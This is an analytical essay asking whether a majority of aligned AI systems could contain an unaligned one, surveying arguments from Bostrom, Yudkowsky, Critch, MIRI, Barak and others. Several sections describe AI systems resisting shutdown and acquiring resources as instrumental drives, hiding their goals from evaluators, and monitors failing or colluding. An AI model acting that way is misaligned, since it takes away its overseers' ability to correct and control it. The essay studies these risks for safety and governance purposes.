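# Whether aligned AI systems can restrain unaligned ones

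## What the question asks and the concepts it needs

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what the people who run them want. Much of the early research was about how the builders of a single very powerful system could give it the right goals. But several companies and governments are now building powerful systems at once, and some may succeed at alignment while others fail. Researchers disagree about whether the aligned systems could restrain the others or whether one failure could undo every success.

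Suppose ten developers each run one AI system, and the systems are about equally capable. Each can do research, write software, find flaws in other people's computers and plan a project over many months, at least as well as human experts. Nine of them try to do what their developers want. The tenth pursues a goal that its training produced by accident, and its developer has not noticed. The question is whether the nine can restrain the tenth.

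The answer depends partly on facts the case leaves open, such as how soon anyone notices and whether the nine developers would act together. The topic also contains three questions that people often treat as one.

One issue is whether every AI system must be aligned. Suppose ten developers each build one. If a single unaligned system is enough for catastrophe, then all ten must succeed, and so must every later developer, including any careless group that gets hold of the technology. If nine aligned systems can contain an unaligned tenth, then some failures are tolerable, and the problem is to work out how many.

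Another question is whether the most capable system must be aligned. If nine of ten systems are aligned but the unaligned one has a year's lead, the nine may do little to restrain it. If an aligned system has that lead instead, it might be enough by itself, even if all the others were unaligned. Someone can therefore think a few unaligned systems are tolerable and still insist that none of them be the most capable.

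Both questions assume a given mix of aligned and unaligned systems. The mix to expect depends on whether capability and alignment go together. If the methods that make a system capable also make it follow its developers' wishes, the most capable systems will tend to be aligned and the danger will come from less capable ones. If alignment slows a system down, or if a more capable system is better at hiding its goals, the most capable system is more likely to be unaligned.

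### Aligned, unaligned and merely obedient

Paul Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, calls an AI aligned with an operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants. The definition concerns motives, so an assistant that buys apples because it wrongly believes its employer likes them is still aligned. Better knowledge of the employer's tastes would make it more useful but not more aligned. Aligned systems can also misunderstand instructions, miss side effects, or, as Christiano notes, build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one. The nine aligned systems in the ten-developer case therefore won't necessarily restrain the tenth, since they could overlook it or build another unaligned system by mistake.

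An unaligned system pursues goals that its operators do not want, though it need not be hostile to anyone. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, Christiano describes the stereotypical case as an AI whose long-run goal is a lot of paperclips, while humanity wants to flourish. The future is then some compromise between the two, which may be poor for humans if the AI is far more competent than they are.

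An AI can try to do what its operator wants without having good values, so an obedient AI can serve a malicious owner. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) distinguishes an agent that does what its user instructs from one that does what its user intends, and points out that even a clearly expressed intention may be faulty. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) adds that instructions, intentions and preferences can all be unethical, in which case an AI that promotes them brings about bad results.

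In a variant of the ten-developer case, the tenth system works exactly as designed, but its developer wants to overthrow a government. By Christiano's definition, that system is aligned with its operator. To everyone else it is as dangerous as a system with an unintended goal, and perhaps more so, since progress in alignment makes it more reliable at carrying out the operator's plans. The remedies differ because police can arrest the operator, other states can threaten the operator, and the system may stop if the operator orders it to. For the question of restraint, it helps to use "aligned" more narrowly, for a system that tries to do what its *legitimate* operators want, and to treat an obedient system with a malicious operator as a separate case. Who counts as legitimate is a political question that a technical definition can't settle.

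The distinction also matters for the nine. A system with good values of its own might act against the tenth even if its developer disagreed. An obedient system would wait for permission, which its developer might refuse for fear of lawsuits or war. Most of the literature on restraint assumes something closer to obedience, and under that assumption, whether the nine restrain the tenth depends partly on what their developers choose.

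### Why unlike goals can lead to similar conduct

The main reason to think the tenth system's misalignment would matter even if its goal were harmless is that it might pursue that goal by harmful means. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. The transcript of his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) applies the argument to a robot built to play chess. The robot can't play chess once it is switched off, so shutdown is a very bad outcome by its own standard and it will act to prevent it. It will also try to get more matter, energy and computing time, because these would let it play more or better chess, and nothing in its goal gives it a reason to avoid hurting others along the way. Both tendencies follow from having the goal of playing chess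 and being able to plan, without anyone programming them in.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, states the standard form of the argument as two theses. The *orthogonality thesis* holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, which is something an agent wants for its own sake. The *instrumental convergence thesis* holds that agents with a wide range of final goals, in a wide range of situations, would find the same means useful and so would probably pursue them. Bostrom lists five such means: survival, keeping one's present goals unchanged, greater intelligence, better technology, and resources.

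Bostrom gives the examples of a machine whose only goal is to calculate the decimal places of pi and another whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. The goals have nothing in common, and neither involves people. Yet the first machine could calculate more digits if it had more computers and electricity, and the second could recheck its total more times if it had more instruments and computers. Each would fail if somebody shut it down or gave it a different goal. Each therefore has a reason to gather resources and to remove anyone who could interfere. Bostrom concludes that people might count as threats and would certainly count as physical resources.

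The thesis has limits that matter in the ten-developer case. It predicts which means a system will value but not what the system will do, since a cleverer agent may find routes that no human thought of. Bostrom's pi machine cooperates with people only as long as cooperation yields more digits, so a spotless record from the tenth system would be weak evidence of its goals. Seeking resources doesn't show that a system is unaligned either. Unless its designers have taught it to accept shutdown, a system that sincerely wants to help its operator also has reason to survive and acquire more computers, because both let it help more. Bostrom adds that an agent unsure whether it has powerful rivals faces strategic considerations that nobody yet fully understands, so we can't tell from the thesis alone whether AI systems with different goals would fight or reach an agreement.

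The orthogonality thesis is the claim that a very capable system could have terrible goals. It is compatible with almost any rate at which real training methods produce such systems.

### Decisive advantage and the number of powers

How the tenth system would use its resources depends on what it could achieve against the other nine. The central concept is a *decisive strategic advantage*, from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Katja Grace's chapter summary for a reading group, *Superintelligence 7* (2014), gives his definition as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) proposes a more specific test, that the holder has an effective countermeasure to every move its opponents could make. Both definitions compare one actor with all the others combined, so being the strongest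 of ten is not enough. How far ahead an actor would have to be is disputed because, as *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out, a system that could dominate rivals equipped with today's AI might not dominate rivals only slightly behind it.

Capability is also different from strategic advantage. Grace observes that the copies of one AI program might together be far more capable than the rest of humanity without giving anyone a decisive advantage, because different parties control different copies. If one of the ten developers rents its system to thousands of firms and governments, the copies work for employers who compete with one another, and they would have to act together to take over.

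An actor with a decisive advantage could use it to set up a *singleton*. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the major features of its domain. A superintelligent machine that no one could thwart would be a singleton, and so would a world dictatorship or a democratic world republic. A moral code could also produce one if enough agents adopted it and favored others who followed it, giving holdouts a reason to join. By this definition, the nine aligned systems might form a singleton without any of them dominating the rest, provided their developers agreed on common rules and could enforce them on the tenth. According to Bostrom, a singleton could end arms races and solve other coordination problems, but if it went bad, so would the whole civilization.

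A world dominated by one AI system or its owner is *unipolar*, and a world with several systems of comparable power is *multipolar*. The ten-developer case starts out multipolar, and much of the disagreement is about whether it would stay that way. To show why this matters, *The Polarity Problem*, a draft by Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, nearly reverses the case and supposes that each new superintelligence has only a ten percent chance of being aligned. If one system defeats all the others, there is a ten percent chance that the winner is on humanity's side. If a large population of systems survives, about a tenth of them will be aligned, so humanity is certain to have some advocates. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively prefer the second outcome, but concede that people could die as bystanders if the systems fought one another for long. Christiano's interview with Filan suggests a gloomier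 reading of the same proportions. He imagines a society in which machines do nearly all the important thinking and every human has, in effect, ten bad employees. His best guess is that such a society gets what the machines want. An aligned minority can help humanity only if it has enough power to bargain or fight on humanity's behalf.

### What would tilt the balance

In *recursive self-improvement*, an AI improves its own software, or the process that builds its successor, and the improved version is then better at making the next improvement. This could turn a multipolar world into a unipolar one. Omohundro argues that capable systems will want to improve themselves, because a better algorithm raises performance in everything they do afterwards. How far the leading system pulls ahead depends on how fast the systems improve. Suppose two systems double in capability at the same steady rate,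 with the second three months behind the first. This delay is known as the *lag*. If capability doubles every year, the leader is about 19 percent ahead. If it doubles every week, thirteen doublings fit into the same lag, and the leader is roughly 8,000 times as capable.

Attack may be easier than defense, even between equals. The *offense-defense balance* is how much a defender must spend to cancel a given amount spent on attack. In the ten-developer case, the nine have nine times the resources of the tenth, so they can afford to spend three dollars to stop each dollar's worth of attack, but not twenty. The ratio may differ between fields, so the nine might be able to stop the tenth's hacking but not its biological attacks. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, a 2023 paper, gives the example of a very capable model for predicting protein structures, which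 still might not easily find cures for toxic agents that somebody designed with a somewhat weaker model.

The *alignment tax* is the capability, speed or money a developer gives up to make a system aligned. Suppose each of the nine developers uses a fifth of its computing power for testing and supervision, and the tenth uses none. The ten systems may start out equal, but the tenth has more computing power left for growth, and each of the nine developers has a commercial reason to cut back on testing and supervision. If the tax is small, or if customers will pay extra for a system they can trust, the pressure to cut back is weak or even reversed.

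People who agree on these definitions still disagree about how the ten-developer case would end. Some think an unaligned system, whether the tenth or a later one, will eventually win unless the holders of the first powerful aligned system use it to stop anyone else from building a dangerous one, which they call a *pivotal act*. Others expect the nine to use their greater combined resources to watch the tenth, repair what it attacks and shut it down, much as a law-abiding majority deals with criminals. A third group thinks neither side has to win, because systems with different goals may prefer to avoid a damaging war by reaching a settlement backed by threats. Goldstein warns in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that poor information and promises neither side can trust would make such settlements hard to reach between AI and humans. A fourth group sees the nine themselves as the danger, because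 competition rewards the systems and owners that spend least on human interests, and after enough years of it none of the ten may still be aligned.

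## The view that the first aligned system must prevent all rivals

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks that nine aligned systems could not save anyone from a tenth that is unaligned. He makes this argument in *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 essay that Critch (2022) quotes at length in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*. The argument concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people in every field that matters, including science and war. In his view, people have already lost once such a system is running and aims to defeat them, so nobody must ever switch on an unaligned one.

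Yudkowsky's usual illustration is a system that orders proteins over the internet and gets an unwitting person to mix them, which produces a microscopic factory. The factory's products spread through the atmosphere and kill everybody at the same moment. He treats this as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do. If he is right, the nine gain nothing from their greater numbers, because the attack is over before they learn of it.

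Yudkowsky argues that a careful developer can't solve the problem by holding back. Chips are everywhere and algorithms keep improving, so he expects five more actors to be able to destroy the world within two years of the first. Building a system too weak to be dangerous wouldn't stop another laboratory from ending the world six months later. He concludes that whoever holds the first sufficiently powerful system must use it for a "pivotal act" that stops everyone else from destroying the world. His example is to "burn all GPUs", the chips used to train AI. He means this as a rough gauge of how much power the act would take and says he doesn't advocate it.

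Yudkowsky also argues that no weak pivotal act exists, because any system able to keep every other group from building a superintelligence is powerful enough to cause a catastrophe if it goes wrong. Its builders must therefore align a very powerful system on the first try. The plan depends almost entirely on that system's alignment, since its rivals would never be built. The standard of alignment is low in one respect, since Yudkowsky would accept a system with a less than even chance of killing a billion people if it succeeded in preventing rivals.

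### When prevention would be necessary

Much of this argument depends on one hypothetical weapon. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (Herd, 2024) quotes Eli Tyre, another writer on AI risk, on which features of the weapon make it necessary to prevent rivals. Tyre says prevention is necessary if conflict between powerful AI systems comes to center on a form of attack that both favors the attacker or the more intelligent side and is cheap or easy to develop in secret.

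If an avenue of attack favors the attacker, nine aligned systems can't protect themselves from an unaligned tenth, even when all ten are equally intelligent. If it favors intelligence, a slightly more intelligent tenth can beat opponents that have far more money and machines. If it favors neither, the nine can build defenses at least as easily as the tenth can build weapons, so they don't need to strike first.

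Cost and secrecy matter because governments can sometimes ban a weapon they can't defend against. No defense reliably stops nuclear missiles, but building a bomb takes scarce uranium and a large industrial effort that other countries can notice, and only about nine states have one. If anyone could cause a nuclear explosion by running a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass, no treaty would have kept the number so low. The weapon in Yudkowsky's illustration costs a few hundred dollars for someone who knows how to make it, so it is much closer to that hypothetical bomb than to a real one.

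Tyre thinks reality probably meets his condition, both because an attacker can pick whichever front is worst defended and because the balance between offense and defense changes with technology. Armored knights dominated European battlefields until longbows and firearms made them vulnerable. AI that does scientific research could bring changes of that size every few months, so a balance that favors defense when the first such systems appear might last less than a year.

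A skeptic would have to show that no avenue of attack meets the condition, since an attacker needs only one. But Tyre accepts that if none does, many relatively aligned systems could fend off even the most powerful one, as long as its lead is small and they don't collude with it. So he and the people who trust the nine disagree mainly about weapons that nobody has built yet.

The nine systems also have an option between preventing the tenth and fighting it. They might act after it is running, once they can tell that it is hostile but before it has gathered the resources to do much harm. They would need to recognize the danger while the tenth system still had a strong incentive to appear harmless.

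### If every system obeys its owner

Seth Herd, an alignment researcher, reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that any system is unaligned. If the technical problem is solved, he expects developers to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do any intellectual work a person can, and to make it follow orders. He expects this because he thinks obedience is easier to achieve than good values and that the people in charge of such projects like power. The danger then comes from malicious people operating obedient systems.

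In Herd's scenario, AI improves gradually, so the first AGI can't melt the world's chips with tiny robots. Its owners would have to sabotage rival projects by hacking them and then watch the whole world for new ones. They might not dare to try, and an attempt might fail or start a nuclear war. As a result, more and more groups get an AGI that can improve itself. Eventually, one of them orders its system to hide, build self-replicating factories underground or far from Earth, improve itself there, and return with effective weapons.

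Herd compares this to a prisoner's dilemma with many players and a single round. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the others, whatever the others do, although all of them would be better off if nobody did. Players can punish a traitor in the next round when the game repeats, but not if the first attack decides everything. Herd thinks better security for computer networks doesn't help much, because the attacker can prepare somewhere else.

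A commenter on Herd's post objected that the argument undermines itself. If the first attack wins, an early AGI could have carried out a pivotal act, because both require the same capabilities. If a pivotal act is too hard, even a successful attacker can't stop somebody from building a new AI that displaces it.

Herd agreed about the capabilities but replied that people might still not use them in time. A pivotal act can be feasible but bloody, so decent people put it off, and it grows bloodier the longer they wait. The worst actor tends to move first, because people with fewer scruples find it easier to order a robot army or to provoke a nuclear exchange that improves their odds.

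The reply answers the first half of the objection by replacing a claim about technology with one about people. The second half also has a gap, which the exchange doesn't mention. An attacker who wants to rule must keep later rivals from appearing, but one who only wants to destroy need not, because there may be nobody left to build one. The objection therefore works best against attackers with something to lose. Scrupulous groups might also act sooner than Herd first feared. Two days after posting, he added that the danger now seemed so obvious to him that the first groups with AGI would probably attempt a pivotal act before the technology spread, even at considerable risk.

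Herd thinks a handful of governments with superintelligent systems could survive for a while, as the nuclear powers have, but not indefinitely. He hopes the first to have such systems will declare a worldwide moratorium, share the benefits so that other governments accept it, and use their systems to enforce it with as little force as possible.

### One laboratory's act or a shared process

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, accepts that the world may need a drastic change of course but objects to one laboratory planning to impose it. Rivals would fear that a laboratory intending to burn everyone's AI chips might destroy the world by mistake. They would hurry to build a powerful system first and carry out their own version of the plan. Even if nobody carried out the plan, it would make the race it was meant to end more desperate.

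A laboratory that planned to prevent all rivals would also need to hire developers willing to break property laws and cross national borders for what they saw as the greater good. Critch points out that a chief executive might reasonably wonder whether such people would one day leave with a copy of the system and use it against the company.

Critch's alternative is a *pivotal process*, in which many states and companies bring about the same result piece by piece. He imagines, for example, an "AI immune system" in which the internet becomes much more secure and a network of devices can use an electromagnetic pulse to disable hardware that seems to be running a rogue AI. One country might design the devices while others install them on their own territory. Critch argues that this would be safer than one actor's attempt, because the world would change gradually, and easier, because nobody would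 have to fear that a single laboratory was about to seize control. He doesn't predict that humanity will manage it.

Yudkowsky answered in the comments that the proposal sounds gentler only because it is vague. He asked who would run the pulse devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence a country would face if it refused. He wrote that he had chosen the phrase about burning chips to be frank about how frightening any adequate plan would be. Other commenters worried about the detector. A program that recognizes rogue AI must take in a great deal of information and accept constant updates, so it can probably be hacked. A false alarm could also lead to an attack on computers in another country.

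These replies show that sharing the work among many governments doesn't remove the need for force. They are weaker against Critch's point about fear. If ten developers know that one of them plans to disable the rest, each has a reason to race or to strike first. A common system under agreed rules weakens that reason, even if it is just as intrusive once it exists, but it doesn't solve the problem of a developer who never agreed to the rules.

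Critch's immune system also differs in assuming that rogue systems can be stopped once they are running, provided monitors find them before they hide or become too strong. Anyone who thinks a running superintelligence is unbeatable would have to put the controls earlier, on chips and training.

### Prevention by governments

In 2025, MIRI's *The Problem*, which Yudkowsky reviewed, called for controls of that kind. It compares superintelligence to a suicide bomb that kills its maker and everyone else at an unpredictable time, so it makes no difference who builds it. A cautious project may stop voluntarily, but that doesn't stop incautious ones. MIRI wants an effective worldwide ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that they can do it safely.

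As a first step, MIRI proposes an "off switch" for the most advanced AI development. Governments would identify everyone doing this work, track the specialized hardware, and confine the work to a limited number of monitored sites. They would also agree in advance who could order a shutdown and how. MIRI does not think oversight by the United States and a few close allies would be enough. Unlike a pivotal act by an AI, this plan requires no aligned superintelligence, which fits MIRI's view that nobody is close to knowing how to make one. MIRI's leaders put the chance of extinction above 90 percent if governments do not intervene.

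Critics usually answer that no state would stop while its rivals continued. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) tests that claim with a model of two states, a leader and a laggard, each of which either races or pauses. A state that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its system, a figure informed by surveys of AI researchers. A state that pauses avoids this risk but moves more slowly. A safe victory is worth 1, and *C* is the harm that losing control does to each state, measured on the same scale.

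Suppose the rival is pausing. A state then does better to pause as well if

*C* ≥ [*W* / (1 − *s*)] × (1 − e^(−*B*)) × *L* − 1.

*W* is the winner's advantage, which runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means the loser gets nothing. *s* is the chance that a racing winner keeps control, here 0.85. *L* is the state's own chance of losing if both pause. *B* is the boost in speed from racing, equal to (1 − *s*) divided by σ, which stands for uncertainty about the technology. If the rival is racing, the condition for pausing is harder to meet:

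*C* ≥ [*sW* / (1 − *s*)] × (e^*B* − 1) × *L* − 1.

When two states are equal, the winner gets everything, and σ is 0.1, the formulas give thresholds of about 1.6 and 8.9. If both states think losing control would be less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory would be good, both race, which Roussel and colleagues call Preemption. Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does, which they call Safe Harmony. They call the range between the thresholds Trust. In that range, a joint pause and a joint race are both stable, and the outcome depends on what each state expects the other to do.

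A lead can make matters worse. With *C* still at 2, two equal states could pause together. An advantage of 0.2 gives the leader an 88 percent chance of winning if both pause, and the leader then prefers to pause whatever the laggard does. But the laggard prefers to race, because racing while the leader pauses raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent. Roussel and colleagues call this Subversion. It may be the worst of the four for restraining unaligned systems, because the careful state gives up part of its lead to the state that accepts more risk.

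These results depend heavily on how dangerous racing is. If the chance of losing control were 90 percent, which is closer to MIRI's opinion, the threshold for two equal states to keep a joint pause would fall below zero, so neither would break the pause even if it considered a catastrophe no worse than failing to win. MIRI and its critics may therefore disagree less about how states behave than about how likely the winner is to lose control.

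Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see the danger, and cite open letters, opinion polls and the safety institutes that several countries founded from 2023 onward. These are evidence of concern, but they don't show how a government would weigh catastrophe against supremacy. The model also leaves out several things that matter for the ten-developer case. It has only two players, and its creators expect that more would make a moratorium harder to sustain. It omits the problem of checking that a rival has paused. The race ends with the first superintelligence, whereas the pivotal-act argument is largely about the groups that build one later.

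### The pacing proposals of 2026

On July 28, 2026, 1,134 employees of the leading AI companies signed a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The letter, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, points out that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. It stops short of a ban and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for a deliberate slowdown. Mowshowitz notes that the signers want the means to coordinate later and do not call for a change of pace now. The letter restrains no system by itself, and its effect would depend on whether the tools let governments see what others are training and make them stop.

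Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, went further that autumn in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), calling for slower progress in capabilities so that work on preventing risks could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* sets out principles for legislation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, discusses them one by one: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators with the same access as an employee, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a general pacing of the frontier.

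Testers and resident evaluators could restrain a particular unaligned system if they were skilled enough to discover that it was hiding its goals, and if its developer or a regulator then blocked its release.

The speed limit, by contrast, treats aligned and unaligned systems alike. It is a waiting period before a new model may help develop the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has voluntarily adopted 14 days and delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. A wait of two or three months would give testers much more time than two weeks to examine a model before it began to shape its successor, so it might also help them catch an unaligned one.

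Häggström (2026) thinks the voluntary step is close to worthless, as he writes in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He had earlier compared the industry to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 50 kilometers an hour when he ought to stop. After reading about the 14-day wait, he changed the 50 to 85. He assumes, for illustration, that self-improving AI needs six more generations to reach a critical level, in which case the waits would total 12 weeks.

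According to Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei responds to worries about China by arguing that the United States has other ways to hold China back and a large enough lead to take reasonable precautions. This argument may justify slowing American companies, but slowing them wouldn't be prevention in MIRI's sense, because a developer outside the reach of American law could still build an unaligned system.

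On November 30, OpenAI proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people in *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and that passing each one would require proof of adequate safeguards. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. Unusually, the proposal would restrict even aligned systems, because OpenAI fears that people might be unable to control a perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond their understanding. A laboratory that accepted this couldn't build an overwhelming aligned system to police everyone else.

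The company suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Lower perplexity means better prediction and has usually gone with greater ability. Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and welcomed shared measures, but warned that perplexity has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It describes a model after its first stage of training, when it has learned to predict text, and leaves out the later reinforcement learning that teaches it to solve problems and write code.

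Models with similar perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, can differ widely in capability. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 predicted text about equally well but scored 127 and 149 on a scale of general capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. A limit on perplexity alone could push companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. A company could also cheat by building a model that predicts ordinary text worse than its abilities warrant. For example, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) observe in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that someone could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. They still think a limit would do some good as one measure among several.

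A limit on perplexity would slow every developer that kept to it, whatever its system's goals. The demand for safeguards is the part that could restrain an unaligned system, since a company that couldn't monitor its model would have to stop at the limit. But Constantin notes that OpenAI doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. A careless tenth developer could ignore the arrangement.

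Even a slowdown that all ten developers obeyed would not make the tenth system aligned. It would reduce the advantage a given lead provides, making it harder for any one system to overpower the rest. This would help the other nine contain the tenth, but it would also make it harder for the first aligned system to stop all its rivals. On Yudkowsky's premises, joint restraint only postpones the deadline, unless researchers use the time to solve alignment or governments use it to stop progress in both chips and algorithms.

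## The view that an aligned majority can contain an unaligned minority

Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works at OpenAI, argues in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) that humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence if aligned ones have much greater resources. If he is right, the nine aligned systems in the ten-developer case can survive the tenth developer's failure, and nobody has to disable rival laboratories in advance.

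If nine of ten AI systems are aligned, they could contain the tenth in two ways. They could suppress it by finding it, blocking its attacks and shutting it down, which would require winning a conflict. Or they could match it by gathering money, computers and influence as effectively as it does, so that its share of these never grows.

### Suppressing the minority

Barak compares an unaligned superintelligence to North Korea, whose leader, Kim Jong Un, he considers one of the most misaligned people in history. The country has an estimated 50 or more nuclear bombs and probably chemical and biological weapons. With that arsenal it might have ruled the world 200 years ago, but today it is an outcast that ranks 178th in economic output per person. Barak concludes that the harm an unaligned agent can do depends on its power relative to everyone else's. He concedes that a superintelligence with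 no equals could destroy humanity if it wanted to.

Barak treats intelligence as roughly proportional to computing power, which people can use for attack, defense or ordinary business. Order holds today because armies, police forces and other defenders have far more resources than criminals, terrorists and rogue states. AI multiplies what both attackers and defenders can do with their resources, so the balance survives unless AI helps attackers much more than defenders. Barak accepts that the ratio of defensive to offensive resources needed for safety could shift, but denies that it could shift without limit.

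Barak also thinks the difficulty of an attack rises faster than its size, since killing a thousand people at once is much harder than killing the same number in many separate attacks. And attackers may not lack intelligence. Before Pearl Harbor, September 11 and October 7, better intelligence would often have helped the defenders most. Barak adds that the attackers might have called off such attacks if they had foreseen the results, which mostly didn't serve their aims. That offers little comfort about AI, because a system that predicts consequences well would skip the attacks that backfire and carry out the ones that work.

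Barak rejects Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", which holds that some level of technology devastates civilization by default. He expects aligned superintelligences to discover each dangerous technology first, leaving time to prepare, and he cites the COVID-19 lockdowns as evidence that governments can impose harsh measures quickly. Readers who commented on *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* were less sure. One pointed out that countering the pandemic cost far more than creating such a virus would. Another observed that a defense can have a finite price and still be unattainable. For example, people in 1825 could not have deflected an asteroid, although doing so is physically possible.

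Barak's replies show that he does not think a bare majority is enough. He wrote that the aligned side must dominate completely, as the United States dominates North Korea, but not Russia, in nuclear weapons. When a commenter raised mirror bacteria, a possible biological weapon, he imagined 5,000 experts preparing defenses against 50 attackers, a ratio of a hundred to one. The ratio in the ten-developer case starts at only nine to one.

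Even a nine-to-one ratio overstates the defenders' advantage, because the nine developers also have businesses to run. Suppose each of the ten developers owns 100 units of computing power. If the nine use a tenth of theirs for defense, they have 90 units in total, fewer than the 100 the tenth system could use if it turned all of its developer's computing power to attack. It would have trouble doing that while its developer still expected useful work from it, and the nine could move hundreds of units to defense in an emergency if they had warning. Barak wants developers to reserve a fixed and sufficiently high fraction of their computing power for safety research, monitoring and repair at all times.

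The North Korean comparison has another weakness. Other countries have not disarmed North Korea, and it presumably refrains from using its bombs partly because its leaders would not survive the response. An AI with copies hidden on many computers might have less to fear from retaliation. Everyone also knows where North Korea is, whereas the nine developers may not know that the tenth system is unaligned.

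### Finding the minority

Barak considers detection more important than prevention, and he recalls a colleague's remark that alarms do more than locks to keep burglars out of houses. An attacker has to get past an AI system's refusal only once if that is the only safeguard, but has to go unnoticed every time if someone is monitoring every request. Barak was writing mainly about people who misuse AI, but in the comments he extended the idea to a world where a small fraction of AI systems are unaligned.

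People can't read everything that millions of AI systems do, so other AI systems will have to do most of the monitoring. That works only if the monitors don't side with the systems they watch. In *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), Barak argues that today's models have only "bounded misalignment", meaning that their failures are related to the task they were given. A model may follow the letter of an instruction but miss its point, or break an obvious rule because it is too eager to finish. It generally does not pretend to work on the task while secretly pursuing an unrelated goal.

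If this is true, a model doing a job and a model checking it share no hidden goal. Either can fail, but adding monitors or instructing them better raises the chance of catching a failure. The monitors can also be at least as capable as the models they watch, since developers have no special reason to distrust stronger models. Barak can't rule out that secret goals will emerge as models improve, and he wants developers to look for them throughout training, before a model becomes good at hiding them.

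Several commenters on Barak's earlier essay accepted that an aligned majority could win but doubted that there would be one. They argued that the most capable system might copy itself onto most of the world's computers, or that developers who use similar methods might all make the same mistake, in which case all their systems would be unaligned for the same reason. These objections dispute the numbers Barak assumes, not his reasoning about relative power.

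Barak also leaves the decision to use force with people. He wants AI systems to comply with human rules in a reasonable way, and not to overrule their chain of command for a higher principle. He writes in the 2026 essay that a society that depends on heroism from its AI systems has already lost. The nine systems would therefore report the tenth and wait for orders.

### Good AI against bad AI

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made this case in a January 2024 interview with TIME. The interviewer asked what would happen if somebody with an urge to dominate gave an AI that goal. "It's my good AI against your bad AI," LeCun answered. He argued that if an AI behaved badly, by accident or by design, smarter good ones would take it down, as police and armies do with people.

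LeCun relies on the good side being smarter as well as more numerous. He wants companies to publish their models openly, because he expects openness to speed up progress and keep malicious people permanently behind. But a malicious group can download an open model on the day of its release. The good side's advantage would then have to come from more computers, more experts and more time to prepare, so the argument again depends on Barak's ratio of resources.

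The interviewer objected that police and armies have a monopoly on force, which nobody would have if everyone could run powerful AI. LeCun replied that many Americans own extremely powerful weapons even though the police have a legal monopoly on force. Asked whether that was going well, he said he considered guns a much bigger danger to people in North America than AI. His example shows that a society can survive without a strict monopoly on weapons, but not that it could survive if some of those weapons killed millions of people at a time.

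LeCun also thinks that AI systems will not seek power unless people build in a desire to dominate, which evolution gave to humans because they live in hierarchies. This doesn't address Omohundro's example of a chess robot that resists shutdown and gathers resources without any desire to dominate. If Omohundro is right, bad AI will be more common than LeCun expects, and good AI will have more of it to restrain.

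### How an aligned majority might come about

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, describes a possible route to an aligned majority in *Success without dignity* (2023). He imagines a future in which the small community worried about AI takeover gains no further influence and makes no surprising discoveries. Even then, he thinks, systems of roughly human ability might be cheap and easy to align. In that case, developers would align them for ordinary commercial reasons, and aligned systems would greatly outnumber unaligned ones.

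The aligned systems could then do safety research, gather evidence of danger, watch other systems and enforce standards. They might find an inexpensive alignment method that everyone adopts, or demonstrate the danger so clearly that governments impose strict monitoring. They might also fix security flaws so thoroughly that even very capable AI systems can't break out of the computers they run on. Karnofsky expects the advantage to grow, as people and aligned systems use their numbers to make unaligned systems even rarer.

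In Karnofsky's picture, most of the containment happens before any attack. An unaligned system that can't rent computers, open accounts or find an unpatched server may never become dangerous enough to need defeating. His picture is in this respect more reassuring than LeCun's image of police taking down a criminal, because the aligned majority doesn't have to defeat an opponent that has already prepared to fight.

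Karnofsky concedes that unaligned systems might still cause an existential catastrophe when heavily outnumbered, a possibility that Steven Byrnes, another writer on AI risk, had raised. But Karnofsky thinks Byrnes assumes there are fairly simple ways to destroy the world that only draconian measures could stop, and he sees little sign of this in history. Capable people who want mass destruction, even at the cost of their own lives, occasionally appear, and so far none has managed it. He adds that an AI with little hope of winning has less reason to do damage, and that a few human survivors with many aligned systems on their side could still defeat it.

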